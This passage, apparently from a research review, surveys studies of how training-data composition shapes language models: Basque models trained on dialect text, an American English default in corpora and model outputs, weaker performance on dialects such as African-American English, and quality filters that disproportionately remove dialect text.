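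Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025), in *BERnaT*, trained Basque models from scratch, which gives the mix more chance to matter. The models are of the same general type as BERT. One group learned from 1.2 billion words of standard Basque, such as news and Wikipedia. Another learned from 209 million words of "diverse" Basque, made up of social media posts and of books from the sixteenth century to 1975, many of them in dialect. A third group learned from both. The researchers then trained each model on labelled data for 15 tasks. For the largest models, the average scores were:

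| Training text | Nine standard tasks | Six non-standard tasks | Inference in dialect (one of the six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.8 | 73.1 | 74.1 |
| Diverse | 74.5 | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| Both | 77.9 | 73.8 | 72.8 |

The inference task, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, is the only one built specifically around present-day dialects, and the model trained only on standard text did best on it. Azurmendi and colleagues think the task's 392,000 labelled examples, all in standard Basque, overrode the earlier training. The combined model beat the standard one on the other five non-standard tasks.

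They also conclude that diverse text improves results on standard Basque, but that gain comes from a single task, coreference, where the score rose from 58.0 to 69.7. On the remaining standard tasks, the standard model averages 79.2 and the combined model 78.9. It seems safer to say that the diverse text did little harm on standard Basque. The smallest models gained nothing overall from the combination. The poor results for diverse text alone are hard to interpret because that corpus is also about a sixth the size of the standard one.

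*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) studied stereotypes in small models that need only about 30 hours of computing on a single graphics processor. Removing toxic sentences from the training text and, separately, addressing gender imbalance reduced bias. Further comparisons showed that the reduction came from the changes in toxicity and gender balance, not from incidental changes to the text. The small models responded much like BERT, but BERT itself is tiny by current standards.

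### American English as the default

Nobody has published a comparable experiment that retrains a large model on different proportions of American and British English. The most thorough evidence on the two varieties comes from existing corpora and models. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) collected 1,813 matched forms and followed them from training text to the models' answers. Of these forms, 1,538 differ in spelling (*color* and *colour*) and 275 in vocabulary (*elevator* and *lift*).

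A list of words misses differences in grammar and phrasing, so they also devised a score called DiAlign. It splits a text into overlapping runs of two to five words and drops runs that contain names or consist only of words like *the* and *of*. For each remaining run $g$, it looks up the frequencies $f_A$ and $f_B$ in the American and British parts of Google Books from 1950 to 2022. The run then contributes

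$$\log_2 \frac{f_A(g)}{f_B(g)} \times \frac{|f_A(g) - f_B(g)|}{f_A(g) + f_B(g)}$$

A run that is three times as common in American books contributes 1.58 × 0.5, or 0.79, to the American side. Runs containing a listed form count 1.5 times as much. The American score is the American total divided by the sum of both totals, ignoring signs.

DiAlign picked the right country for 93% of 1,500 news passages, half from HuffPost and half from the BBC's coverage of England. The two outlets also differ in topics and house style, so some of that accuracy may not come from differences between American and British English. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest testing it next on independently labelled text with matched topics.

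They then applied both methods to six corpora used to train language models. The DiAlign figures come from 10,000 documents per corpus.

| Corpus | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary | American share, DiAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (novels) | 87% | 75% | 80% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 61% | 72% |
| C4 (web pages) | 75% | 67% | 74% |
| RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77% | 68% | 74% |
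| RedPajama (mixed) | 76% | 66% | 72% |
| Dolma (mixed) | 77% | 68% | 75% |

The vocabulary figures are the roughest, because the counts mostly ignore meaning. *Lift* counts as British even in *lift a box*. Some spellings have the same problem, since *program* counts as American even when a British writer uses it for software.

The paper's conclusion that American English is overrepresented depends on what these shares are compared with. The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so text proportional to the two populations would be about 83% American, which is higher than most of these shares. But many writers in India, Nigeria and Australia also follow British conventions, and counting them would lower the expected American share considerably.

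Before releasing a model, developers train it further on sample conversations and ratings of answers, a stage called post-training. In 21 public datasets for this stage, Nayeem and Rafiei found 28.9 million occurrences of the listed forms, 76% of them American. The American share ranged from 65% to 90% across the datasets.

The text then goes through the tokenizer, a program that cuts it into tokens. A word that splits into more tokens takes up more of the model's input and costs more to process. In nine tokenizers, British vocabulary needed 13% to 19% more tokens than the American equivalents. British spellings needed 3% to 5% more in eight of them, and the ninth showed no significant difference. Part of the spelling gap may be due to length, since *colour* and *programme* are longer than *color* and *program*. The tokenizer's origin mattered more than the developer's location. StableLM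 2, from a British company, splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4 does because its tokenizer derives from OpenAI's.

To measure how well the models predicted each form, independent of token count, the researchers put the forms into sentences such as "The word is *colour*" and kept only pairs with equal numbers of tokens. They tested five model families, each before and after post-training. The British version always had the higher loss, by 0.19 to 0.30 nats per token before post-training and 0.23 to 0.42 after.

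These short sentences give no clue to the variety of English, so they measure the model's default preference. In a six-token sentence, a gap of 0.2 nats per token adds up to 1.2 nats. If the American spelling were three times as common, which is roughly the ratio in the corpora, a perfect model would show a gap of log 3, or about 1.1 nats. The lower gaps are therefore roughly what spelling frequencies alone would produce. More surprisingly, no pair showed the opposite preference in any model, although the balance in the corpora varies from pair to pair. The gap grew after post-training in all five families, but those stages differ in too many ways to attribute the growth to the American share of the data.

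Finally, the researchers asked ten models 300 search queries and 300 questions from Reddit, none of which contained a listed form. They requested answers of 50 words, first in "English" and then in "British English". DiAlign classed these percentages of the answers as American:

| Model | Search, English | Search, British English | Reddit, English | Reddit, British English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
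| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% | 73% | 40% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

The request for British English changed the larger models' answers greatly and the smallest models' very little. This fits the idea that context can override a default if the model is good enough at using it. The remaining 30% to 50% is harder to judge. A 50-word answer may contain no word that differs between the varieties, and DiAlign then relies on slight differences in how often ordinary phrases occur. Answers to the same questions by British people would show how much "American" English the method finds in British writing. All ten models also date from 2025 or earlier.

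The study shows a consistent American lean. As Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge, it doesn't show that the corpora caused the lean, because nobody retrained a model on a different mix.

A preference for one spelling also doesn't mean that a word's learned meaning has shifted. A model that writes *color* may still interpret *colour* correctly, and the study's own check suggests this. At the final layer, the vectors for sentences that differed only in the regional form had an average cosine of 0.989, compared with 0.928 when the researchers scrambled some characters instead. A better test would use words like *pants*, which has one spelling and two meanings. Researchers could give models ambiguous sentences about pants and count how often they interpret the word as trousers.

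*Location Not Found* (2026) comes closer to showing a default in content. In its multilingual tests, models gave the correct local answer but added unrequested American norms in 17.5% of responses on average. Among places that share a language, models also favoured the more populous ones. The logarithm of population explained 41% of the variation in this bias, while population itself explained 14%. The paper treats this bias as a structural property of training, but population is only a stand-in for the amount of text from each place.

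### How well models predict different varieties

Dunn's regional embeddings came from separate corpora, whereas a large language model is trained on text from many regions together. In 2024, *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* tested whether such models fit text from all regions equally well, using English tweets from areas around 927 airports. Each of its 86,186 samples contained one tweet for each of 250 everyday keywords, such as *money* and *school*, to keep topics similar across regions. The researchers measured the perplexity of six models from the OPT and BLOOM families on each sample, with lower perplexity indicating a better fit.

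The models predicted tweets from North America and the United Kingdom best and those from South and Southeast Asia worst. They did worse on tweets from Australia than on those from Argentina, Spain and Mongolia, so the difference between native and non-native speakers doesn't fully explain the pattern. People who tweet in English from Mongolia are presumably an unusual group, though. Performance also varied far more between places within India and Indonesia than within the United Kingdom. Mostly the same places were hard for both model families, and the pattern was much the same for larger and smaller models.

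High perplexity can come from unfamiliar grammar or unfamiliar place names, and the measure can't be used to tell them apart. The researchers also did not know where the training text came from. All six models date from 2022 and have at most three billion parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Newer models still have trouble with some varieties of English. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families the same reasoning problems in standard American English and African-American English. Every model had a higher loss on the African-American English version. The average difference was 0.56 nats per token, which corresponds to about 75% higher perplexity.

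Uncertainty about which variety a passage is written in cannot explain a gap that large. Even if only one document in a thousand were in African-American English, a perfect model would lose at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, on a whole passage, which is 0.07 nats per token over 100 tokens. Either the models had too few examples, or the text is inherently harder to predict. The second is quite possible, because spelling varies more in a dialect without a written standard, and logic puzzles in African-American English are rare anywhere. Yang trained no models, so the study can't separate these causes.

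When Yang fed the models single characters instead of their usual tokens, the accuracy gap between the two versions widened in five models and narrowed in four. The tokenizer's word splitting at the time of use, a popular explanation for the gap, is therefore not the main problem, though it could still have affected what the models learned in training. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points with African-American English, compared with 1.2 points or less for translations and random typing errors. A similar gap appeared in GPT-5.5.

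*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) covers more varieties of English. It took questions that each model had answered correctly in standard American English, so the starting score was 100%, and rewrote them in other varieties. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini then got 95.2% right in Chicano English, 92.3% in African-American English and 88.8% in Singaporean English. The much smaller Gemma 2B got 78.4% right in Singaporean English. These losses somewhat overstate the effect of dialect, because some of the original correct answers were lucky and any rewording would lose a few of them.

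Similar gaps appear in languages other than English. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026), models generally predicted dialect text less well than standard text in German, Italian and Arabic. In *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026), ten models tested on regional words generally did best on those from Spain. Scores on yes-or-no questions correlated with the amount of text available online from each country, while scores on multiple-choice questions correlated with how similar a country's vocabulary is to Spain's. With only 21 countries, one or two unusual ones could change either result.

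*Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) tested language models' knowledge of time and place and found no advantage for Western, richer or more densely populated countries. The models did better with places whose names they predicted easily, probably names that were common in the training text. This would still be an effect of corpus composition, but one that varies more by individual name than by region.

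### What quality filters remove

Before training, developers filter web text to remove pages in other languages, offensive text and low-quality writing, and each filter can change the balance between language varieties. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African-American English in 12 corpora, using a classifier that earlier researchers had developed on tweets.

| Corpus | Documents classed as African-American English |
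|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its block list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages only) | 0.0009% |

The true shares may be lower still. Three native speakers checked a sample of the documents that the classifier picked from C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the classifier was 50% to 60% confident, but in only 23% of those where it was over 90% confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of artists, such as Lil Wayne. The classifier must also have missed some texts in the dialect, but nobody has measured how many.

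Even the texts with real features of African-American English often misrepresented it. The speakers thought that 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and that most of those were not written by a human. Some came from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. At least 12% of the documents classed as African-American English in C4 shared phrases with hip hop lyrics, which hardly resemble how people would write to a chatbot.

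C4's block list removes any page containing a listed offensive word. It cuts the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but cuts the documents classed as African-American English from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. It also changes which features of the dialect remain. Sentences without a form of *be*, such as *he running*, are among the most common features before filtering and much rarer afterward.

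Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters, which use trained models instead of word lists. They compared texts classed as African-American English with an equal number classed as mainstream white American English, all from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African-American texts. In a second test, most filters favored transcripts of ordinary conversation over tweets and lyrics. The web contains few such transcripts, so a less strict filter alone would mainly add lyrics and social media posts.

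The study did not train models on the filtered and unfiltered text, so it doesn't show how much a filter contributes to gaps like the one Yang measured. The experiments on Québec French and Basque suggest that restoring the removed text would not automatically help. Informal Québec text lowered scores on Québec expressions, and diverse Basque text didn't improve inference in dialect. For African-American English, the obvious experiment is to train one model on text from before a filter and another on the same number of tokens from after it, then test both on writing by native speakers.

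With political sources too, researchers can know what a corpus contains without knowing its effect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched the web collections behind the FineWeb corpora and found 118 million articles, in 114 languages, from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns or heavily influences. The paper cites earlier studies of how left- or right-leaning training text shifts a model's behaviour, but its own experiments supply state media articles when a model answers a question. Articles aimed at foreign audiences made the answers differ more from one language to another. This shows how such text can affect answers when a model is given it as a source. Measuring its effect through training would again require models trained with and without it.
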